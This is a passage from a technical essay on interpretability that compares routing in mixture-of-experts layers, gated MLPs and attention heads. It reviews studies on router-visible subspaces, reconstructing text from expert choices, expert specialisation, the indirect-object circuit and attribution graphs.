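The outputs differ by 3. Pairing the neurons in the order shown attributes 4 to the gate and −1 to the up branch. But the order of neurons inside an expert is arbitrary. Reversing the order of expert 2's neurons doesn't change its function, but it changes the attribution to 6 for the gate and −3 for the up branch. So even with the symmetric identity, the split depends on how the neurons are numbered.

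We could try to avoid this by treating all the experts as one very wide MLP, in which every neuron of an unchosen expert has a gate of zero. Each neuron would then be its own partner. But to calculate ū_n, we would need the up activations that unchosen experts would have had. The model never computes these, so the split would depend on numbers that had no effect on either output.

If both sentences go to the same experts, the comparison makes sense inside each expert, with the router weight as a third factor. The layer's total contribution is well defined whether or not the experts match, because it is added to the residual stream as in any other layer. Vicidomini used this to compare two Granite models, which have expert layers, with ordinary models, measuring how strongly each component pushes the stream towards the "true" side of a direction that separates true from false sentences.

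| | Ordinary models | Smaller Granite model | Larger Granite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +1.14 to +1.63 | +1.14 | +1.12 |
| MLP or expert layer | −1.43 to −0.41 | −0.58 | +0.47 |

Vicidomini suggests that the expert layers behave differently because the two sentences in a pair may go to different experts, but didn't check how often this happens. The evidence for a difference is also weak, since the smaller model's figure is within the ordinary range.

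### Where the memory analogy cuts an MLP

Geva and colleagues, who treat an MLP as a lookup table, divide it in another place. They count a neuron's whole activation as the selection and its fixed output vector as the stored content. For a SwiGLU neuron with output vector w_out, the two cuts are

gate and up: silu(p) × (u · w_out)

memory: (silu(p) · u) × w_out

With p = 2 and u = −3, both cuts give the same output, −5.28 w_out. The first has a routing weight of 1.76 and a content of −3 w_out, and the second has a routing weight of −5.28 and a content of w_out.

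The memory cut and the gate-and-up cut resemble attention in different respects. The memory cut's lookup table works like an attention head without the softmax, except that its stored values are fixed, while a head's value vectors change with the text. In the gate-and-up cut, the content does change with the text, and freezing the routing leaves a linear map. Freezing the selection in the memory cut leaves a constant vector, which can't be used to study how the content depends on x.

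The memory cut is better for describing what a neuron does across many inputs. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer language model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* makes a similar case, as its title indicates.

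The stored values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words, then compared the top word with the one that followed the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two words matched for up to 3.5% of values in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% by chance, and almost never matched in the first ten layers.

A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. The lookup table therefore describes individual neurons better than it predicts a layer's output.

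The gate-and-up cut is more useful for questions about one particular input, such as what passed through the open gates. In expert layers, though, the memory cut has the advantage that two inputs can be compared coefficient by coefficient even if they go to different experts. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its expert's router weight gives a single coefficient, which is zero if the expert didn't run, and the output is the sum of fixed vectors weighted by these coefficients. The comparison doesn't show whether a coefficient changed because of the router, the gate or the up branch.

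### What training compares

Attention and routers use nearly the same rule to adjust their scores. Let ∇C be the gradient of the loss C with respect to the layer's output. For an attention score s_ij,

∂C/∂s_ij = A_ij ∇C · (W_O W_V x_j − out_i)

Training raises the score if moving the output towards position j's content would reduce the loss. For the score s_e of a chosen expert, the formula is

∂C/∂s_e = g_e ∇C · (E_e(x) − out)

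An attention head gives some weight, however small, to every position it can see, so training takes all of them into account. Most neurons in a gated MLP also receive some signal. But the derivative for an unchosen expert is zero, so training gives the router no information about whether that expert would have done better on the token.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested how much this matters. They took a model's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they compared the router's usual set of experts with 32 other sets of the same size, sampled from the highest-scoring experts. They changed the set in one layer at a time and measured the probability that the model gave to the next token of the solution. They called a token "confident" if its average probability under the alternative sets was above 90%, "fragile" if it was 50% or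 below, and "ambiguous" if it was in between. The results below are for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Tokens | Share of tokens | Probability, usual choice | Probability, best choice | Usual choice is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

On fragile tokens, the best alternative raised the probability by about 20 percentage points. The gap was 12 to 25 points in the last layers of three other models. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar counterfactual routing to reduce false statements about rare facts.

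I think these figures make the router look worse than it is. The researchers identified the best of 33 choices after seeing the correct token, which no router can do. A choice of average quality would rarely be the best of 33. On fragile tokens, the usual choice was among the top ten 37% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. The router therefore seems to pick a fairly typical option from those it scores highly, rather than an especially bad one. But on these tokens its scores do little to identify the better options.

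Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to favor alternatives that had done better. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B both became slightly more likely to solve a competition problem within a given number of attempts. This shows that the existing experts could support somewhat better answers with their weights unchanged. The reason for the gain is less clear. On the original solutions, the usual choice's average probability on fragile tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, although the set of fragile tokens changed slightly.

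A more direct remedy is to give the router information about every expert during training. According to *ProbMoE* (2026), DenseMixer does this with an approximate gradient that includes the outputs of all the experts. The model still runs only the top few experts at inference, but training has to run them all, which loses much of the computational saving of expert layers.

Routers also have to spread tokens across experts, a constraint that ordinary attention and MLP gates don't have. Without it, a few experts can receive most of the tokens. One common remedy is a load-balancing penalty, λN Σ_e f_e P_e, where N is the number of experts, f_e is the share of token assignments that went to expert e, P_e is its average router probability, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes the router toward neglected experts, but as Yoon and colleagues point out, its gradient doesn't depend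 on what any expert outputs, so it can't indicate which expert would have suited a particular token.

A newer method adds a bias to the scores of underused experts. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) uses a version in which the bias affects which experts run but not the weights on their outputs. An expert can therefore be selected partly because it was underused earlier in training, while its weight still depends on how its original score compares with the others'.

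*Redesign Mixture-of-Experts Routers with Manifold Power Iteration* (2026) notes that standard training doesn't explicitly require a router's weights to match those of its experts, but Ahrac and colleagues show that the two become linked anyway. When token x goes to an expert, gradient descent changes the expert's row in the router, its gate weights and its up weights along the same direction, x. All three therefore accumulate a record of the tokens the expert has received. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, higher router scores were associated with stronger signals in both the gate and up branches of the chosen expert. So although a researcher can freeze the router and the inner gates separately, their responses to the input are not independent.

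The load-balancing penalty seems to weaken this link, because it changes every expert's row in the router for every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with the penalty and one with the bias method. The average cosine similarity between different experts' rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty, depending on the layer, and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias. The first model also had a penalty on the size of the router scores, so load balancing may not account for the whole difference.

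## Whether routing decisions carry content of their own

Ahrac and colleagues found a link between a router's weights and its experts' weights, which suggests that routing and content respond to some of the same features. The link doesn't establish how much we can infer about the content from the routing, which is the question of informational separation. This is easiest to measure in expert layers, because the routing for each token is a short list of experts.

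Routing is unlikely to be completely separate from content. The router and the experts read the same vector, so unless every token gets the same experts, the routing must reveal something about that vector. The useful question is which facts about a token its routing reveals, and how precisely.

### The part of the vector that a router reads

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the vector entering an expert layer into a part that affects the router and a part that doesn't. Let h be that vector and R the router's matrix, which has one row per expert, so that the experts' scores are Rh. The rows of R span a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are experts. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, the two parts are

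h_vis = V Vᵀ h

h_blind = h − h_vis

The visible and blind parts of h are at right angles and add up to h. Every row of the router matrix R lies in the subspace that contains the visible part, so R h_blind = 0 and h_blind does not affect the scores. For example, a router with rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) gives h = (2, 1, 5) the scores 2 and 3. The visible part is (2, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5), so replacing the 5 with any other number leaves both scores unchanged.

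Ye and colleagues call the first part "control" or "router-visible", and the second "content" or "router-blind". The router-based names are less misleading, because the chosen experts process both parts. An expert's gate branch computes W_gate h_vis + W_gate h_blind, and its up branch does the same with W_up. Given the link that Ahrac and colleagues found, the visible part may even affect the chosen expert more than its size suggests.

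The split needs no training, so the researchers could apply it to six models of very different designs.

| Model | Dimensions of h | Experts per layer | Largest possible share of dimensions in the visible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 1.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
| Granite 4 Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 4.0% |
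| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |

They trained probes on each part, using about 2 million tokens of web text, to predict the highest-scoring expert at the same layer and at the next one.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy for the current layer's expert | Accuracy for the next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% figure serves as a check on the method because the router picks the top expert by comparing linear functions of the visible part, and a linear probe can learn those functions. Ye and colleagues base their main conclusion on the other figures. They argue that the information that drives routing at one layer becomes irrelevant at the next, while the experts turn the blind part into the next layer's control signal.

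"Irrelevant" seems too strong, because 35% accuracy is far above chance with 32 to 128 experts. In a related test, probes trained on a random 2% of the vector's entries identified the current expert only 1–6% of the time.

The blind part's advantage at the next layer also has a geometric explanation. If the next router reads directions unrelated to the current router's, nearly all of those directions fall in the current blind part, because it contains at least 94% of the dimensions. A similar explanation applies to their finding that the blind part changes little between adjacent layers (cosine similarity 0.75–0.90) while the visible part changes a lot. Each layer only adds to the stream, so most of the stream persists. The visible parts at two layers lie in different subspaces, so they can point in different directions even if they encode the same facts. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry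 and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) aligns the routers' coordinates across layers and models the change from one layer to the next with a single linear map. If this map works well, some of the apparently new control signal at each layer is the previous layer's signal expressed in different coordinates.

### Orthogonal parts can predict each other

The blind part doesn't affect the current router, yet it predicts the chosen expert about 67% of the time. So the two parts share information even though they are orthogonal.

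In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) use an idealised model to show how this can happen. They prove that one attention layer followed by one expert layer can handle sentences that combine a template with a fact, such as "Paris is in France" or "English is spoken widely in Canada", by separating the template from the subject. One attention head extracts the template, another extracts the subject, and the two results occupy separate dimensions. The router uses the template to pick an expert, which then looks up the subject.

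This separation is about as clean as we could ask for, but the subject still reveals the routing. In their example, "Paris" and "Madrid" occur only with "is in", and "English" and "Hindi" only with "is spoken widely in". A probe that reads only the subject could therefore predict the expert every time, even though the router ignores the subject. If every subject occurred equally often with both templates, the same probe would be right half the time. The correlation comes from the text, so changing the router's weights cannot remove it.

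Nandakumar and colleagues prove only that suitable weights exist. When they trained models on synthetic facts, experts matched tasks much more clearly under a training objective that explicitly rewarded this match than under the standard objectives.

The difference in size between the two parts makes the probe results harder to interpret. The blind part has 15 to 89 times as many dimensions as the visible part, depending on the model, so we would expect a probe to find more of almost anything there. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026), which tests whether routing shows that a text was in the training data, includes a suitable control, which projects the same vectors onto a random subspace with as many dimensions as the router's. Ye and colleagues report no such comparison for their two parts.

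### Normalisation before the router

The guarantee that the blind part can't affect routing depends on which vector the researcher splits. Models usually rescale the residual stream before the router reads it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, give the formula for four models, three of which are also in the table above:

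h = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)

Here x is the residual stream, RMS(x) is the square root of the average of its squared entries, and γ is a learned vector of scaling factors. The guarantee is exact for h. To apply it to x, the projection has to use the rows of R diag(γ) instead of those of R, and the blind part still has an indirect effect because every entry of x contributes to RMS(x).

Enlarging the blind part of x raises RMS(x) and shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The scores keep their order, so the router still picks the same experts, but it weights them more evenly. If RMS(x) doubles, scores of 2 and 1 for two chosen experts become 1 and 0.5, and the experts' softmax weights go from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.62 and 0.38.

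If the router adds a fixed bias to each expert's score, scaling the scores can change even the choice of experts. Suppose two experts have scores of 1 and 0.8 before biases of 0 and 0.15. The router chooses the first expert, by 1 to 0.95. If the scores are halved and the biases stay the same, it chooses the second, by 0.55 to 0.5. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, give a formula with such a bias for gpt-oss-20b, one of the six models.

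Ye and colleagues describe h as the residual stream, but their formula for the scores is correct only for the normalised vector. The 99% accuracy is easier to explain if they split the normalised vector, in which case the guarantee holds.

The visible part can also include a component that has no effect on routing. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the choice of experts nor their softmax weights, so scores of 5 and 4 have the same effect as 3 and 2. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that, in a simplified model, a load-balancing penalty pushes the router to make the direction shared by all tokens add the same amount to every expert's score. That direction can therefore contribute to the scores, and so to the visible part, without influencing which experts run. Subtracting the average router row from every row, as *Evidence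 for Shared Routing Geometry* does, removes this equal contribution.

### How earlier layers set later routing

If experts at one layer prepare the routing at the next, we should be able to trace a router's scores back to those earlier experts. Li and colleagues do this by holding RMS(x) at its actual value, much as Golden does. The router's score for each expert then splits into sub-scores, one for each component of the stream (the token's original vector and every earlier layer's output).

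A component's influence on routing can be measured by how much the amount it adds to each expert's score varies across experts. A component that adds 3 to every expert's score has no influence, because the differences between the scores stay the same, while one that adds 2 to one expert's score and subtracts 1 from two others' can change which expert runs.

In OLMoE, the influence of the token's original vector on routing falls rapidly with depth. Attention outputs matter most in the first few layers, and after that the outputs of earlier expert layers usually matter more. A few experts have lasting effects. Expert 9 in the second layer influences routing most strongly around four or five layers later, with another peak near layer 10. Li and colleagues found that setting its sub-scores to zero changed the rankings of the chosen experts in three later layers much more than doing the same to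 any other expert in its layer. Expert 9 also controls whether a particular expert in the fifth layer runs, and the two strongly affect the layers after that only when they act together.

This is the expert-layer counterpart of Q- and K-composition between attention heads, since one component uses the content another writes for its routing. It also limits what a researcher can conclude from one layer's blind part. *RARE* (2026), a method for steering expert models, edits only the blind part at a chosen layer, but it needs further corrections because the edit can still change later routers' scores.

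### Language and token identity

Ye and colleagues also used probes to find where each vector stores the language of the text, the token's position and the token itself (for the 100 most common tokens). At every layer of all six models, the blind part contained more information about these features than the visible part. The gap was largest in the middle layers and narrowed towards the first and last layers. They conclude that surface features like these do not drive expert selection in most of the network.

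For language, separate evidence supports the claim about middle layers. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) finds that different languages use the most similar experts in those layers, and *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion. In *RA-MoE* (2026), the experts used for the same task in different languages overlapped about 8.4 times as much as those used for different tasks. That comparison included only problems that the model solved in all three reference languages but failed in Japanese, so the ratio may not hold more generally.

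The claim is weaker for token identity. In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write 851 short sorting programs from one prompt and compared the experts chosen at corresponding positions. The model runs 8 of its 256 experts for each token, so two random sets of 8 would share about 0.25 experts on average. The table converts their overlap measure into the approximate number of shared experts for pairs of programs that compile to different code.

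| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 38 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

Context matters more in the middle layers, where different tokens have the most experts in common. But matching tokens still share about five of their eight experts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that token identity is nearly absent from the routing. Some of that overlap may reflect the tokens' function rather than their identity, since a semicolon probably does the same job in two sorting programs. The experiment covers only one model and one prompt.

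The routing also clearly depends on more than the token. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compares the routing that led a model to produce the same token, the marker that ends its answer, on ten problems. Answers to the same problem had similar routing, with less than 5% mixing between problems. Wang and colleagues show the same for the word "apple" in gpt-oss-20b. In the first layer, the word activates many of the same experts in an everyday sentence as in one about programming, but the overlap shrinks in later layers.

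### Expert paths

A single choice among 32 experts sorts tokens into at most 32 groups, so many different tokens must share a group. Ye and colleagues suggest looking instead at a token's path, the sequence of top-scoring experts across several layers. They plotted the paths of 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list and colons in clock times followed visibly different paths, although the token is the same.

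Ye and colleagues then collected paths for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, and grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and the Chinese term for blood lipids. Another contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with similar meanings. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths. If every path were equally likely, only one or two pairs of tokens would share a path. They describe thousands of coherent groups, so the choices at different layers must be strongly related.

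*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports similar patterns, with some paths handling mostly punctuation and others handling names or verbs such as "said". These patterns appeared in models with ordinary routers as well as in the paper's own design.

Because the blind part has no expert choices, Ye and colleagues used clustering to find out which part of the vector produces such groups. In each of the nine layers, they separately sorted the visible parts, the blind parts and the full vectors into 32 clusters. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters at all nine layers and drew ten tokens from each of 100 groups.

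| Clusters based on | Distinct tokens among ten |
|---|---|
| Visible part | 4.3 |
| Full vector | 1.4 |
| Blind part | 1.1 |

At least 95% of the groups of each kind passed an automated test of whether they made sense. The blind part's groups passed trivially, because each consisted almost entirely of one repeated token. The visible part's groups combined different words with a similar function.

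I think this is the strongest evidence in the paper that the router's directions are special. But the figure of 4.3 is for clusters of vectors, and the paper gives only examples for exact expert paths. Clustering 32-dimensional vectors also differs from clustering 2,848-dimensional ones, so a random subspace would be a valuable control here too.

### Recovering the text from the routing

If mid-layer routing groups words by function and discards their exact form, the text should be hard to reconstruct from it. Nuriyev and Kulp tried to reconstruct text from the routing in all 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of the 32 experts in each layer. For every token, they recorded which four experts ran in each layer, but not their order or weights. They trained decoders on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in passages of 32 tokens, and tested them on another 10 million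 tokens.

| Decoder | Uses the routing of | Tokens recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer MLP | One token | 63.1% |
| Transformer | All 32 tokens in the passage | 91.2% |

Nuriyev and Kulp also calculate how much information the routing could hold. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry at most

log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits

The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, and singling out one of them takes

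log₂ 201,088 ≈ 17.6 bits

if all are equally likely. One layer's choice therefore can't identify every token, even with perfect use of every combination. All 24 layers together could carry up to 363 bits.

Actual routing uses much less of this capacity because some combinations are far more common than others. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that it carries about 7 to 10 bits per layer, with an average of 8.6 and a total of 206. At that rate, three layers would be enough to identify a token if each layer provided new information about it. But the early layers largely repeat one another, and much of the information concerns the context. The 206 bits are therefore an upper limit on what the whole path reveals, and most of them don't identify the token.

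The path through all the layers can carry precise information even if the choice at each layer is coarse. Suppose three layers each divide eight words into two groups, and each division splits the groups made by the others in half. One choice leaves four possible words, two choices leave two, and all three identify the word. Wang and colleagues explain that single choices are coarse because the router is linear. Two tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores, but tokens with different vectors can also get similar scores. In five models, they found both similar and different scores among pairs of tokens with very different vectors.

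The two studies also measured different layers and different numbers of experts. Ye and colleagues studied paths through layers 8 to 16, where they found the least information about token identity in the visible part. They followed only the top expert, and the choice of that expert carries at most 5 bits per layer. Nuriyev and Kulp used all four experts and included the first and last layers, where even Ye and colleagues find that token identity affects routing.

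The 91.2% partly reflects information from neighbouring tokens, because a decoder that has recovered most of a sentence can often predict a missing word from ordinary patterns of language. The 63.1% better measures what one token's own path reveals, although that path also depends partly on the earlier text.

A decoder trained only on layers 8 to 16 would test the disagreement directly. If it recovered most tokens, the claim that mid-layer routing bypasses token identity would be wrong. Nuriyev and Kulp haven't measured recovery from a subset of layers. But their results rule out informational separation for the routing as a whole, since the full set of routing decisions reveals most of the text the model is processing.

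### Whether one expert has one job

A trained decoder can use patterns that no person would recognise, so successful recovery doesn't mean individual routing decisions are easy to interpret. Two studies of individual experts reach different conclusions about this.

*RouterInterp* argues that an expert typically serves many unrelated features. One expert, for example, responds both to preprocessor directives in C or C++ and to herbs and spices. For each expert, the paper takes the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predict when the expert runs, uses a language model to write a short description of each feature, and sorts the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert covered only one topic, its 20 features would all fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 under random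 assignment, so experts have some thematic coherence, but not much.

The paper suggests two causes for the experts' mixed roles. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering. Load balancing may also encourage mixed roles when training batches are small, because a batch with only a few topics still has to use all the experts. The method might exaggerate the mixing slightly, since it assigns each feature to at most one expert and may split a topic across several experts.

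In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee first examined the neurons inside experts, testing 12 models on 58 concepts such as parts of speech and code elements. For each concept, they trained probes limited to a few neurons and kept the best result from any layer or expert. The probes often needed only one neuron in mixture-of-experts models but more in dense models. The advantage was greater in models that run a smaller share of their experts, and OLMoE did better than a dense model with seven times as many active parameters.

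The comparison favours expert models in two ways. The probes for each expert used only tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. The search for the best result also covered every expert in every layer, which gave expert models many more chances of success. I still expect some real difference, because the trend with sparser routing also appears among the expert models, but its size is uncertain.

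These findings are compatible with the other study, since an expert can have one clean neuron for preprocessor directives and another for herbs. The studies disagree about whether one short description can predict when an expert runs. Herbst and colleagues wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from the 20 passages where it wrote most strongly to the residual stream. They conclude that experts perform specific tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. In both studies, a language model used the descriptions to predict which other passages would activate each expert. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.

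| | *RouterInterp* | *The Expert Strikes Back* |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of each description | 45 features, with passages that do and don't activate the expert | 20 passages with the strongest output |
| Test passages with and without the expert | 15 and 85 | 10 and 10 |
| F1 score for always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| F1 score of the descriptions | 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b, 0.60 in OLMoE | Above 0.8 for most experts |

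The second test is easier because half the passages are positive and it accepts a looser match. *RouterInterp* also applied the method of Herbst and colleagues to its own test, where the scores fell to 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. In OLMoE, 19% of the experts scored exactly zero because their descriptions were too narrow. We would expect this if the strongest passages show only one of an expert's several roles.

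Herbst and colleagues also wrote new prompts to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to the predicted word. On prompts written for other experts, it failed to run 80% of the time. The 80% figure is weak evidence of specialisation, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an expert chosen at random would fail to run 87.5% of the time. The results for matching prompts are more convincing and suggest that the descriptions capture something the experts do.

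*RouterInterp* is the better guide to when an expert runs, because its test includes ordinary cases as well as the strongest ones. But its descriptions are far from complete. With the sparser of the paper's two autoencoders on gpt-oss-20b, if 15 of 100 passages used an expert, the descriptions would identify about 10 of them and wrongly select about 11 of the other 85.

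## Whether the routing itself can be explained

A list of the features that make an expert run doesn't explain how those features got into the residual stream. Similarly, a plotted attention pattern shows where a head attended but not why. Oskin nonetheless calls the content side of a head the opaque half. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, where they call the question of why models attend where they do the core remaining problem.

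### How one head's content enters another head's routing

An attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of two vectors when the other stays fixed. With B = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d, the score between positions i and j is

s_ij = x_iᵀ B x_j

Both vectors are sums of what earlier components wrote, so the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of components. Take an induction head that reads a stream to which one earlier head has added its output. Let t_j be the original vector of the token at position j, A¹ the earlier head's attention pattern and M₁ its product W_O W_V. The induction head's score then includes

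Σ_k A¹_jk t_iᵀ B M₁ t_k

This is the K-composition term. If the earlier head attends mostly to the previous token, the sum compares the current token with the token just before j, which is the comparison induction needs.

Suppose t_iᵀ B M₁ t_k is 4 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. If the earlier head gives the previous token a weight of 0.9, a match adds 3.6 to the score and multiplies position j's attention by about 37 relative to positions without a match. If the weight is 0.5, a match adds 2 and the factor is about 7. The induction head's routing therefore depends on both the earlier head's content, through M₁, and its routing, through A¹. Q-composition has the same form, with the earlier head's output on the query side.

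### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example in a trained language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object and the only name that occurs just once. GPT-2 small assigned the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

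To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The replacement reached only one chosen target, such as a later head's queries, and everything after the target ran normally. Working backwards from the prediction, they identified 26 heads in seven classes. The main chain is below.

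| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Output enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Induction heads, through their keys |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | S-inhibition heads, through their value vectors |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | S-inhibition heads, through their value vectors |
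| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | The second "John" | Name movers, through their queries |
| Name movers | The final "to" | "Mary" | The prediction |

The name movers' content is simple because they copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed names directly through these heads' value and output weights, the same name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The difficult part of the task is therefore making the name movers attend to "Mary". A researcher who froze these heads' attention pattern would learn that they attended to "Mary" and copied it, but not how the model detected that "John" was repeated.

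According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the S-inhibition signal that steers the name movers mainly carries a position rather than the name "John". That position determines whether the name movers avoid the first or the second name in the opening clause.

The circuit has gaps. If researchers remove the name movers, backup heads partly replace them. Wang and colleagues also did not study the MLPs, although GPT-2 small can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The name movers' routing may therefore depend partly on the selection inside MLPs.

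### What attribution graphs leave out

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The nodes are transcoder features, and each edge measures one feature's effect on a later one. The researchers hold the attention patterns constant to make these effects linear.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what an attribution graph can omit. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model attended to that token rather than another one, even though induction depends on that choice. The edge also adds together every route through the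 attention heads, so it doesn't identify which heads carried the information.

An edge can be accurate without explaining why the attention weight is high or low. Suppose one head carries a feature with an attention weight of 0.8, and the feature would have an effect of 5 at full attention. The edge is then 4. On a similar prompt, the weight falls to 0.1 and the edge to 0.5. Each graph gives the correct effect for its own prompt, but neither explains why the weight changed. Kamath and colleagues say that this omission made the original graphs useless for many prompts.

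### Expanding the score into pairs of features

Their remedy, published in July 2025, uses the bilinear form of the score:

1. Train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer, so that x_i is approximately Σ_f a_f(i) v_f, where v_f is the direction of feature f and a_f(i) is its activation at position i. A constant and an error term make up the rest.
2. Substitute this sum for both vectors in the attention score. This gives Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) a_g(j) v_fᵀ B v_g, plus terms that involve the constants and errors.
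3. Sort the terms by size. Each pairs something at the query position with something at the key position, and together they add up exactly to the score.
4. For each edge in the graph, calculate how much each head contributed. For an earlier feature s and a later feature t, a head's share is a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) A_ij. The researcher then reads the query-key terms of the heads with the largest shares.

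The last step is necessary because a model has many heads, and the query-key terms alone don't show which of them affected the answer. This step is also why the method uses autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders alone. Features in adjacent layers have only single heads between them, but for features further apart, the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them.

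In one example, Haiku outputs "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Features on the "banana" token feed a feature for plausible properties in the yellow case, while similar features on the same token feed a feature for discordant statements in the red case. The content coming from "banana" therefore doesn't clearly explain the difference.

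Researchers found "concordance heads", in which the combination of yellow and banana raises the attention score and that of red and banana lowers it. In "discordance heads", the signs are reversed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose yellow has an activation of 2 at the query position, banana has an activation of 3 at the key position, and their weight product in a concordance head is 0.5. The attention score is then 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. If "banana" competes with one other position whose score is 0, it gets 95% of the attention. If red replaces yellow with the same activation and the weight product becomes −0.5, the score falls to −3 and "banana" gets 5%.

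To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues raised a "red" feature and lowered a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads in the yellow prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. In this circuit, the attention weight carries the result of the check, so an analysis that treats the weight as fixed would leave out the most important step.

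The method explains scores rather than attention weights, which also depend on the scores of other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for those positions too, but they have no automatic way to find the important inhibitory ones. Some position encodings also affect the score without appearing in the residual stream. Because the new graphs use autoencoders, effects through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt in question. In a multiple-choice example, the researchers traced the model's choice to a "correct answer" feature, but error terms prevented them from finding how the model computed that feature.

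Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a later tool from the same group, to examine a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head's routing and content can be explained separately. The main query-key term matches vowel sounds at line ends, while the content side copies the line break, as in ordinary induction.

Another head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The query-key terms make sense for individual years and suggest that the head does this for years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the terms had not shown. So an exact account of the score on each prompt still may not give a rule that predicts the score on new prompts.

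### Other ways to trace attention

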